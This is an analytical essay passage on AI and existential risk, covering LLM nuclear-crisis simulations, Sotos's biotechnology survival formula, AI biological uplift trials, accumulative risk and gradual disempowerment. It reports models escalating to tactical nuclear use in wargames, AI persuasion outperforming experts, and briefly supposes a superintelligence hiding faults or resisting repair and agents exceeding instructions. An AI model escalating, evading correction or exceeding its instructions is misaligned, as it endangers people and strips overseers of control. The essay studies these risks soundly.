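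A few researchers have studied how language models would behave if they advised leaders or stood in for them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, though all-out strategic attacks were rare.

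Those results should be read cautiously. The study covered only 21 games, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. The models played fictional leaders in a game that included nuclear use among the available moves, and their choices had no real consequences. Behaviour also depended on the framing, since GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a deadline approached. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to both language models and 214 national-security experts. It found considerable agreement overall, though the models tended to be more aggressive in some conditions. Neither experiment shows that a model would start a war, but both give a reason not to assume that its advice would be cautious, and an officer with six minutes would have little time to examine that advice.

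### How far one can count on correction

Many people who take existential risk seriously doubt that failures of this kind threaten civilisation. They argue that faulty automation gets noticed, because its victims complain and its losses appear in the accounts, and that engineers then repair it, as Boeing did. Societies learned to live with steam boilers, aircraft and electricity through a long series of accidents, none of which put civilisation at stake. On this view, a superintelligence is different because it might try to hide its faults or resist repair, which a faulty program does not do. Capable agents that exceed their instructions may make this distinction less clear, but it clearly holds for MCAS and Robodebt.

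The history supports much of this objection. All five failures ended, and officers corrected all the nuclear false alarms. The objection also fits most systems now in use, where an error harms some people and everyone else is still free to correct it.

Seeing a failure is not enough to stop it, however, because correction takes time and somebody has to be willing to do it. Robodebt's failure was visible within months, but the scheme lasted three years because the institution that could have stopped it wanted the money. The staff at Knight were willing to act, but they could not understand the fault in 45 minutes, and their repair made it worse. Boeing did not fix its software in the more than four months between the crashes. In a nuclear alarm, a failure could become visible only after missiles had been launched, and they cannot be recalled.

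The protection in 1979 and 1980 also depended on separate sensors. If a single AI system combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, one fault could corrupt both, and checking one against the other would no longer be an independent test. A command post could avoid this kind of correlated failure, for instance by keeping one channel of raw data that bypasses the system and having staff practise with it.

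Even a nuclear war started by mistake might not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, because soot in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That would leave perhaps two or three billion survivors, and whether the catastrophe was existential would depend largely on whether they could rebuild. In *The Precipice* Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century. That figure includes deliberate wars, so faulty automation accounts for only part of it. He made the estimate before anyone was seriously proposing to use language models in military staff work. Someone who thinks such systems will make false alarms more frequent, or harder for officers to doubt, should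 raise it, and should raise it further if they also doubt that the survivors would recover.

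## Narrow software in human hands

Unlike unreliable automation, savant software can do harm even when it makes no errors. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, ranks this danger above superintelligence. He argues that many people can already engineer microbes capable of causing a pandemic, that narrow software will add to their number, and that a superintelligence would then make little difference to humanity's chances. He states the argument as a formula, which makes it unusually easy to test.

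### Central and peripheral systems

Sotos splits every threat into a central system, which decides what to do, and the peripheral systems through which it acts on the world. A central system may be a person, a computer or both together. Peripheral systems include weapons, laboratories, power grids and words, since a pamphlet can help start a revolution. An intelligence without any peripheral system threatens nobody, because it is like a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move or speak.

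The power to destroy lies in the peripheral systems. An asteroid has no intelligence and could still end civilisation. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to have about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled a security apparatus. Sotos infers that, for any given peripheral system, people helped by savant software will pose much the same threat as a malevolent superintelligence, and sooner. Bostrom's book describes a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into producing it. Sotos finds the scenario coherent, but he thinks malicious people with specialised software would produce a plague first, using their own staff and laboratories.

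Sotos adds that this order of events is almost inevitable, because a superintelligence must by definition excel at biology, so extremely capable biological software has to exist first. This follows only if the abilities arrive one at a time. A general system could become good at biology while becoming good at everything else, with no separate savant beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant" in much the same way. It endorses her criticism of the common assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence. If progress doesn't follow that line, Sotos's order is plausible but not guaranteed.

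The restriction to a *given* peripheral system matters too. In his chart of threats, Sotos lists "new inventions" as something only a superintelligence would bring. He replies that it would not need to invent anything if people had left existing means of mass killing unguarded. That seems right, but it makes superintelligence unimportant only while those means remain unguarded.

Among existing peripheral systems, he worries most about biotechnology. By his count, only two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, can start a civilisation-ending nuclear war. Biotechnology needs no heavy industry, and it has enormous public support because it cures diseases. The same knowledge can produce medicines or weapons. Biological design is a search through a vast number of possibilities, most of them useless, and software can narrow that search. Software can also make scarce expertise available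 to people who lack it. Savant software could therefore increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

### The survival formula

The formula comes from work on a different question, why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) suggested that biotechnology tends to destroy civilisations before they spread to other stars.

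Suppose that N people can each end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any one year. They act independently, and the first to act succeeds. The chance that a particular person does nothing in a given year is 1 − P, so the chance that all N do nothing is (1 − P) multiplied by itself N times. Over y years, the chance that civilisation survives is therefore

(1 − P)^(Ny).

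The median survival time is the number of years at which this chance equals one half. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(0.5) = Ny ln(1 − P), and so

y = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P)).

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, and the formula reduces to about 0.69/(N × P), so the result depends only on the product of N and P. It stays the same if there are ten times as many people and each is a tenth as likely to act.

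In Sotos's main example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. Civilisation's median survival time is then 231 years. Adding a newly created superintelligence as the 3,001st biologist shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists the median is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. Even a superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous as a biologist would count only as a hundred more biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event".

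The fall from 28 days to seven hours looks large partly because it measures time lost rather than added yearly risk. With P at one in a million, the 3,001st actor and the 30,001st each add about one in a million to the yearly risk. The 30,001st removes less time because a civilisation with a median of 23 years left has less time to lose.

Sotos also describes a ceiling effect. If people already have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, a murderous superintelligence can add at most one percentage point over that period. As he puts it, "No superintelligence can bring more risk than humans leave open." The arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling applies to whichever danger one counts second. If one started with a superintelligence that was 99 per cent certain to kill everyone, the biologists could add only one point. The effect therefore supports Sotos's argument only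 if the danger from people is close to certain.

### A more dangerous superintelligence

Sotos does consider the case of a superintelligence far more dangerous than any biologist. He cites a 2008 survey in which existential-risk researchers gave a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligent machine would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to his opponents, he raises this to 5 per cent *a year* and applies it to the end of civilisation. He notes that such a machine is equivalent to 50,000 additional people at his usual P. The last column below shows the results of putting it into his formula.

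| People able to end civilisation | Median survival | Loss from one more such person | Median survival with a superintelligence at P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | about 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | under 7 hours | about 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | about 11 minutes | about 3.0 years |

The superintelligence shortens the median survival time by well over nine tenths if there are 3,000 capable people, but by less than a quarter if there are 180,000. Below about 50,000 people, it adds more yearly risk than all of them combined. The claim that superintelligence is unimportant therefore depends on a large number of capable people. Sotos more or less accepts this, since he argues that 50,000 such people are a nearer and more likely prospect than software with the goal of killing everyone.

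Another of his examples weakens his argument. To allow for the cost of a biological weapon, he supposes that only the world's 2,755 billionaires could afford one, which gives a median of 251 years. He calculates that the median would fall to 4.2 years if a single billionaire had a 15 per cent yearly chance of acting. That one exceptionally dangerous actor would matter far more than the other 2,754 together, and people who fear superintelligence expect it to be an actor of that kind.

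### How many people, and how likely

The figure of 180,000 is roughly how many scientists published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Publishing on a technique doesn't make someone able to end civilisation with it. Sotos admits that his discussion of numbers is speculative, and he was more careful in the earlier paper, where he described these scientists as a reservoir of competence and said that far fewer were engineering artificial organisms. In that paper he counted only people who could both make or obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, which at the time meant about two people, the American and Russian leaders.

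His near-future illustration in that paper used 10,000 people and a P of one in ten million, which gives a median of nearly 700 years. The 2021 figures of 180,000 people and one in a million give a median of less than four years. The product of N and P is 180 times larger, and the later paper contains no measurement that would justify the change, only the statement that one in a million is "probably too low".

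Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus. He estimated that about 89,000 people have the ability (range 23,000 to 405,000), which is close to Sotos's figure, but he put the yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic at only 0.15 per cent. That is roughly one in 60 million for each capable person, about a sixtieth of Sotos's P. The outcome is also much less severe than the end of civilisation, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths. Presumably far fewer than 89,000 people could cause a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

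Other expert estimates also make Sotos's figures look high. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, whose median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent. Sotos's figure of 180,000 people implies a yearly risk of more than 16 per cent that civilisation ends. Even his figure of 3,000 implies 0.3 per cent, the same as the specialists' median estimate for a far smaller disaster. Forecasts of unprecedented events are weak evidence, but Sotos offers no evidence for P.

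We can learn a little from civilisation's survival so far. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation since Sotos finished his paper in August 2021, it would have had about a 39 per cent chance of lasting until December 2026. That is too likely an outcome to refute him. Someone who in 2021 thought his figures and a negligible risk equally likely should now give his figures a probability of about 28 per cent. Even that adjustment is open to dispute, because nobody would have been left to notice the opposite result. Survival also doesn't help distinguish a low risk from a moderate one, since with 3,000 such people the chance of surviving these years would have been over 98 per cent.

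Smaller disasters are more informative. A pathogen that ends civilisation is much harder to produce than one that causes a local outbreak, and most plots fail. If the yearly risk of the worst outcome were 16 per cent, one would expect a long list of failed attacks and smaller epidemics. Righetti notes that terrorists have very rarely carried out biological attacks.

### Shared conditions and defence

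The formula treats the actors as independent, but they live under similar laws and depend on the same state of technology, so a mistake about one person's chance of success is likely to be a mistake about everyone's. With 180,000 people and P fixed at one in a million, the chance of surviving twenty years is 2.7 per cent. If it is equally likely that everyone's P is 1.9 in a million or that everyone's is 0.1 in a million, the average P is the same, but the chance of surviving twenty years rises to about 35 per cent, because in half the cases the danger is small for everyone.

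Sotos claimed in the earlier paper that letting P vary around its average could only shorten expected survival. He was right about differences between individuals, but uncertainty that affects everyone in the same way lengthens expected survival. Dependence can also shorten it, for example if one attack inspires others, so assuming independence could make the estimate wrong in either direction.

The formula also has no separate term for defence. In 2017 Sotos let good defences reduce N, reasoning that a person whose weapon others can stop is not able to end civilisation. That is coherent, but the later count of 180,000 excludes nobody on those grounds. He expects defence to lag behind attack because a microbe can spread before anyone has a remedy, living things are easier to damage than to repair, and an attacker needs only one method while defenders have to prepare for all of them. These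 are good reasons to expect imperfect defences, but they don't justify setting their effect at zero. Sotos himself says that distancing worked well against covid-19 when people did it.

The size of the existential risk also depends on which outcomes count. Sotos includes a collapse in which humanity loses so much technology that it could no longer send signals to other stars, while Ord's definition includes a collapse only if it is permanent. If one collapse in twenty were permanent, the yearly existential risk from 180,000 people would fall from more than 16 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A superintelligence with a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing extinction would then be the larger danger, even on Sotos's highest estimate of N.

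### Is a superintelligence just one more actor?

In the formula, a superintelligence can differ from a biologist only in its P. In practice, it could also increase N by giving its knowledge to other people, or run as many copies. It could learn from a failed attempt, whereas the formula gives every actor the same chance each year. But a well-behaved superintelligence might invent defences that reduce N sharply. Sotos mentions this hope in a footnote and dismisses it as hubris.

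He has a better answer to the fear that a superintelligence would be unstoppable. However clever a machine is, some plans require physical things that don't yet exist, such as billions of doses of a virus, and people could intervene while these are being produced. He also points out that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year. Human resistance therefore need not be hopeless, but the machine's P could still be high, because a delay helps only if people notice the danger and act in time.

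These objections weaken Sotos's ranking of the threats more than his practical advice. Keeping dangerous peripheral systems out of reach protects against both malicious people and malicious machines, whichever turns out to be the greater threat.

### Does AI add capable people?

Sotos also needs the premise that software below the level of superintelligence increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. Researchers study this as "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes better knowledge from better performance at the bench, which it calls real uplift. Describing a dangerous project is much easier than carrying it out, especially for people without training. Until recently there was hardly any evidence about uplift at the bench. At the end of 2024, *The Reality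 of AI and Biorisk* found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk.

The best evidence now comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks modelled on producing a virus, using harmless materials. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time with safety filters switched off. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

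The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish.

The trial was too small to settle the matter, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI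 reducing the chance of success by a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half, but they make a very large effect of mid-2025 models on a typical task unlikely.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most exact biological detail, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors.

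The result surprised the experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's forecasts from before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' median forecasts, 30 and 40 per cent, were further off than those of generalists with a good forecasting record. After learning the outcome, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Most still expected AI to become more useful, and the median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2030 was that 11 per cent of people with AI would succeed.

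### Newer models and biological design tools

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, at least in written and computer-based tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reports that leading models score about 52 per cent on a virology test on which experts score about 22 per cent. It describes AI's help as large for information and substantial for biological design, but low and uncertain for the whole path from an idea to a working weapon. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that require both biology and programming, the best models matched or exceeded human experts. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Such robots could take over some of the manual work that defeated the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

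Evidence about people using 2026 models is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a hypothetical biological project. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The sample was small and included one extreme result, nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the company was assessing its own product. Comparing two models is also a better test of whether one more release adds to the risk than of how much AI helps overall.

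Even a large uplift would not increase the danger in proportion. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, because he assumes that the newcomers are less likely than trained biologists to try. His range for the 1.0 per cent estimate is 0.15 to 13 per cent. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected an even weaker connection. They roughly doubled their estimate of the outbreak risk when asked to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. Sotos does not account for this, because he uses a uniform P, which means that new members of the group are as inclined to destroy civilisation as the old ones.

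Nearly all this research concerns general-purpose language models, which are not savants in Sotos's sense. Specialised programs that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate fit his description much better. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, assessed 57 advanced tools of this kind. They rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for a closer look. The ratings concern potential for misuse, and nobody has measured how much such tools increase the number of people who could cause a pandemic. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a tool's risk depends on its setting, including who can obtain it, what they already know and whether they can turn its output into something physical. A specialised program that only experts can operate mainly helps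 people already counted in Sotos's N.

General agents may change that. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, considers agents that can plan a project and run specialised biological software by themselves. A user could then ask for a result in ordinary language without knowing how to use the software. Such a combination of savant software and a capable agent would weaken the protection that comes from specialised tools being hard to use. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimate may not hold for novices who have extra tools of this kind or automated laboratories.

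## Catastrophe by accumulated damage

In Sotos's formula, civilisation either ends in a given year or carries on exactly as before. The formula cannot represent a society that grows weaker every year until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause a catastrophe in this way without superintelligence.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

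Kasirzadeh uses "decisive risk" for the usual picture, in which one abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by Bostrom's paper-clip machine, causes extinction or irreversible decline. She contrasts it with "accumulative risk", the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

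The smaller disruptions include disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs, which researchers usually treat separately from existential risk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI, said that the ethical concerns of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, these harms could become existentially serious in combination.

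She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a large system affect one another, and describes four stages. The first is a perturbation, a small disturbance such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads through a network, as when one firm's trading error triggers automated responses at others. Next, the effects compound, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the disturbance returns to its source and grows with each loop. Finally, at some threshold, one more small disturbance tips the whole system into a different state.

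A gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The expected total, including the first failure, is then 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. That is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until nothing is left to fail. If closer connections between systems raised R over several decades, most years would look much like the year before, and the danger would become obvious only as R approached 1.

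One such cascade blacked out most of Italy in September 2003. As Buldyrev and colleagues describe in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), power stations shut down, which disabled parts of the communication network that helped control the grid, and this shut down more power stations. Engineers restored the supply within about a day, so the damage need not be permanent even when a cascade runs through all four stages.

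### A perfect storm in 2040

To show how such a process might end civilisation, Kasirzadeh describes an imaginary world in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation and Rights infringement. In this world, AI assistants and agents run homes, cities and businesses, and everyday objects such as refrigerators exchange data. She offers the scenario as an illustration rather than a forecast, so she can invent some of the facts. How far it supports her hypothesis depends on which steps she argues for and which she assumes.

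| Step in the scenario | Argued or stipulated |
|---|---|
| AI-made propaganda makes rational public debate almost impossible | Partly argued, from research on how recommender systems and assistants influence people; the scale is stipulated |
| Criminals turn household devices into networks that can attack power grids | The method is described; its growth to this scale is stipulated |
| Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens | Weakly argued, from a 2022 study in which software designed toxic chemicals |
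| Democracies and dictatorships both adopt mass surveillance, and citizens censor themselves | Argued, from spyware scandals in Greece and Poland and studies of self-censorship |
| Automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones appear | Stipulated |
| A coordinated cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once | Stipulated |
| Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to cooperate and regional wars spread | Argued in outline, from the connections between these systems |
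| Civilisation cannot recover | Stipulated |

The best-supported steps in the scenario are the ones closest to the present, and they contribute little to the final collapse. Surveillance has the most evidence behind it but contributes hardly anything, and the deadlier pathogens play no further part in the scenario. The collapse depends mainly on the cyberattack, an already fragile economy and a public that no longer believes what it hears.

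The AI in this scenario is also more capable than the slogan about stupid machines suggests. New jobs don't appear because AI systems maintain and improve themselves and also do creative work. These systems are far more capable than a faulty welfare program, though not superintelligent, and they would probably have to be better agents than those of 2026.

Any story with this many steps is improbable as a whole. Kasirzadeh could fairly answer that the hypothesis doesn't depend on this one, because many other combinations of harms could lead to the same result. Most steps in the table do have substitutes, since a drought could replace the cyberattack, or a banking crisis could replace the lost jobs. But every version needs a reason for the last row, where the survivors never rebuild, and the scenario gives none beyond the size of the disaster.

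### Risk factors and weak points

A more modest claim is that today's AI makes other catastrophes more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Ord's idea of a risk factor to trace how this could happen. They assume no AI with human-level general intelligence, and most of their examples concern systems that existed in 2022.

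In one of their pathways, two nuclear powers race to develop AI. They may then trust each other less, spend less on shared problems and become more likely to fight. The race might also lead developers to neglect safety, making an uncontrolled advanced AI more likely. Another pathway begins with the systems that choose what people see online, which favour content that holds attention, often by making people angry. A divided and misinformed public is then less likely to accept vaccines in a pandemic or support action on climate change. In a third, surveillance leads to permanent dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

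Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that such pathways exist, but they do not estimate how much risk each one carries. In their climate example, they cite a figure of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for training one language model, which is less than a hundred-millionth of what the world emits each year. Newer models use far more energy, so the figure is out of date, but the question of how much risk is involved applies to every pathway in their diagram. They acknowledge that they set aside the ways AI might reduce these risks.

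Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, start from the society that suffers the damage. They borrow a scheme from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society, such as buildings that fall down when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, so a badly built town is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. A "boring apocalypse" is a collapse that an ordinary hazard can cause because vulnerability and exposure have grown so much.

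They divide vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a system to deflect asteroids, or because people have built something badly, such as flawed computer chips used all over the world. People maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. A spy agency that finds a hole in the software running a power grid may keep quiet about it to use it against a rival.

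Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can change the risk a lot. If AI raised hazard, vulnerability and exposure by 30 per cent each, the risk would be about 2.2 times what it was (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). If AI lowered each by 30 per cent, the risk would fall by about two thirds. Nobody has measured the three factors on a scale that allows this calculation, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than for estimating risk. Liu and colleagues also allow for hazards so extreme that the other two factors hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

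In their examples, narrow AI, which is good at only one thing, could do both good and harm. Software that analyses surveillance data could help to catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also identify people for a dictator to arrest, or reveal where another country has hidden its nuclear weapons. A country that fears losing those weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to use them early.

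### Gradual disempowerment

Small changes could also add up to an existential catastrophe without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a world in which economies keep growing and governments keep working, but people lose their influence over both. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers may refuse to shoot for a government that treats their families too badly. Votes and boycotts are the visible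 means of control, but they get much of their force from the need for human labour.

If AI did the work, these pressures would weaken. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that did not, and countries would face the same choice as they competed with each other. People might still live well on investments or state payments while having less and less say. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, presents a version of this as a flowchart, from widespread AI use, through the loss of viable jobs, to people being unable to pay for basic needs.

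Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, but people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it than people whose taxes fund it. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps democracies can survive the change if their institutions are strong enough beforehand, but this has never been tested in a country where citizens' work had no economic value.

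Gradual disempowerment would be slow, but it would still require AI well above today's in reliability and range. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that can outcompete people in almost every role in society, including decision-making, art and companionship. These machines need not be superintelligent, because a system can replace a worker by being equally good and cheaper, but replacing soldiers and police would also require capable robots. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they cite, gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result, but his forecast covers the period after someone has developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board. So someone who rejects the standard arguments about superintelligence because such machines seem far off cannot treat gradual disempowerment as a danger from today's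 AI.

The process would also be hard to recognise in time. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and fall steeply before it has taken over the last ones. If that is right, we could infer little about what comes next from years of rising wages. This also makes the theory hard to test, because both rising and falling wages would be compatible with it.

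### Measured effects on work and persuasion

There is better evidence that AI causes small disruptions than that these add up to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. People at the start of their careers often do the tasks that are easiest to automate. The economists did not find general job losses.

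Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies cut back after a hiring boom during the pandemic, and a change in American tax rules made software development more expensive. All of this happened around the time chatbots appeared, and much of it affected the same occupations. The first version of the Stanford group's study, in 2025, compared workers within the same firm, which removes any shock that hits the whole firm equally but not one that hits junior programmers harder than their colleagues. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations it studied. But its data covered earlier, weaker systems, and a study of employed people may miss those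 whom firms never hired.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the job losses would be far smaller than in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. Young workers in highly exposed jobs make up a small share of the workforce. If that share is 2 per cent, a 19 per cent shortfall is equivalent to about 0.4 per cent of all jobs, roughly a hundredth of the losses in her scenario. Destabilising an economy would take a much larger shock, and making the damage permanent would take another long series of events.

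Automation doesn't have to be very good to harm workers. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) use the term "so-so" technologies for machines that are just good enough to replace people but hardly more productive. Suppose a firm pays £100 in wages for a task. Software that does it for £20 saves £80, which the firm can pass on in lower prices or spend on expansion, and some of that money creates work elsewhere. Software that does it for £98 saves only £2, but the worker still loses the whole job. So-so automation therefore displaces people without producing the wealth that might compensate them.

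So-so automation is the economic effect that best fits AI short of superintelligence, since mediocre systems are the most likely to displace workers without raising productivity much. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the three decades before their study, American automation displaced workers faster than it had previously, while new tasks for people were created more slowly and productivity grew more slowly. These changes hurt many people, but American institutions continued to function. So-so automation may also limit its own spread, because a firm that would save only 2 per cent has little reason to adopt it quickly.

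AI already seems to be very good at persuasion. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that people acted on what the AI told them, whereas many persuasion studies measure only opinions. Of the three findings, this one comes closest to a step in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because existing systems can do what the step requires.

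But people in an experiment have agreed to take part in the conversation, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention first, and opponents with the same technology will be trying to persuade them of something else. Whether skilful persuasion damages public debate also depends on what people come to believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than two thousand Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. These experiments measure the effects of single conversations. To measure the accumulative risk, a study would have to track whether trust and shared knowledge are declining across a whole society, and how much of any decline is due to AI.

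### Would the damage be permanent?

History gives some reason to doubt that a collapse would be permanent. When the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, Greece lost writing for roughly four centuries, then adopted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but the population had largely recovered within two centuries. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere. She cites covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

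Her reply has some force. The Greeks could learn to write again because their neighbours still could, and a worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours. But connection explains only how a collapse could become global, not why it would be permanent. People in Mesopotamia, China and Central America developed farming, cities and writing independently, so civilisation can arise without outside help. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have books, tools and refined metal that the first farmers lacked, although they would have less easily mined coal and oil. Covid-19 is a poor example of lasting damage, since world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and grew by about 6 per cent in 2021.

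Permanence is easier to explain in the case of gradual disempowerment, because no rebuilding would begin while the new system was working well by its own standards. A government with an automated police force could suppress a revolt, and people whose labour nobody needed would gain little by going on strike. Gradual disempowerment is a more complete route to existential catastrophe than the perfect storm, although it requires more capable AI.

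The two types of risk are also harder to separate than they look. Kasirzadeh writes that once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation could trigger cascading failures". Yet the trigger in her scenario is a coordinated attack on the power grids of three continents, which is a large, abrupt event. If the wars that follow became nuclear, a second such event would probably cause most of the deaths. One could therefore describe her scenario as a decisive catastrophe that earlier damage made more likely, which is close to what Ord means by a risk factor. Kasirzadeh can answer that a healthier society would have survived the same attack, so the damage was as necessary as the attack. That seems right, but then her hypothesis mainly adds a cause of decisive catastrophe, and the practical question is how much of the total risk would disappear if the damage did not build up.

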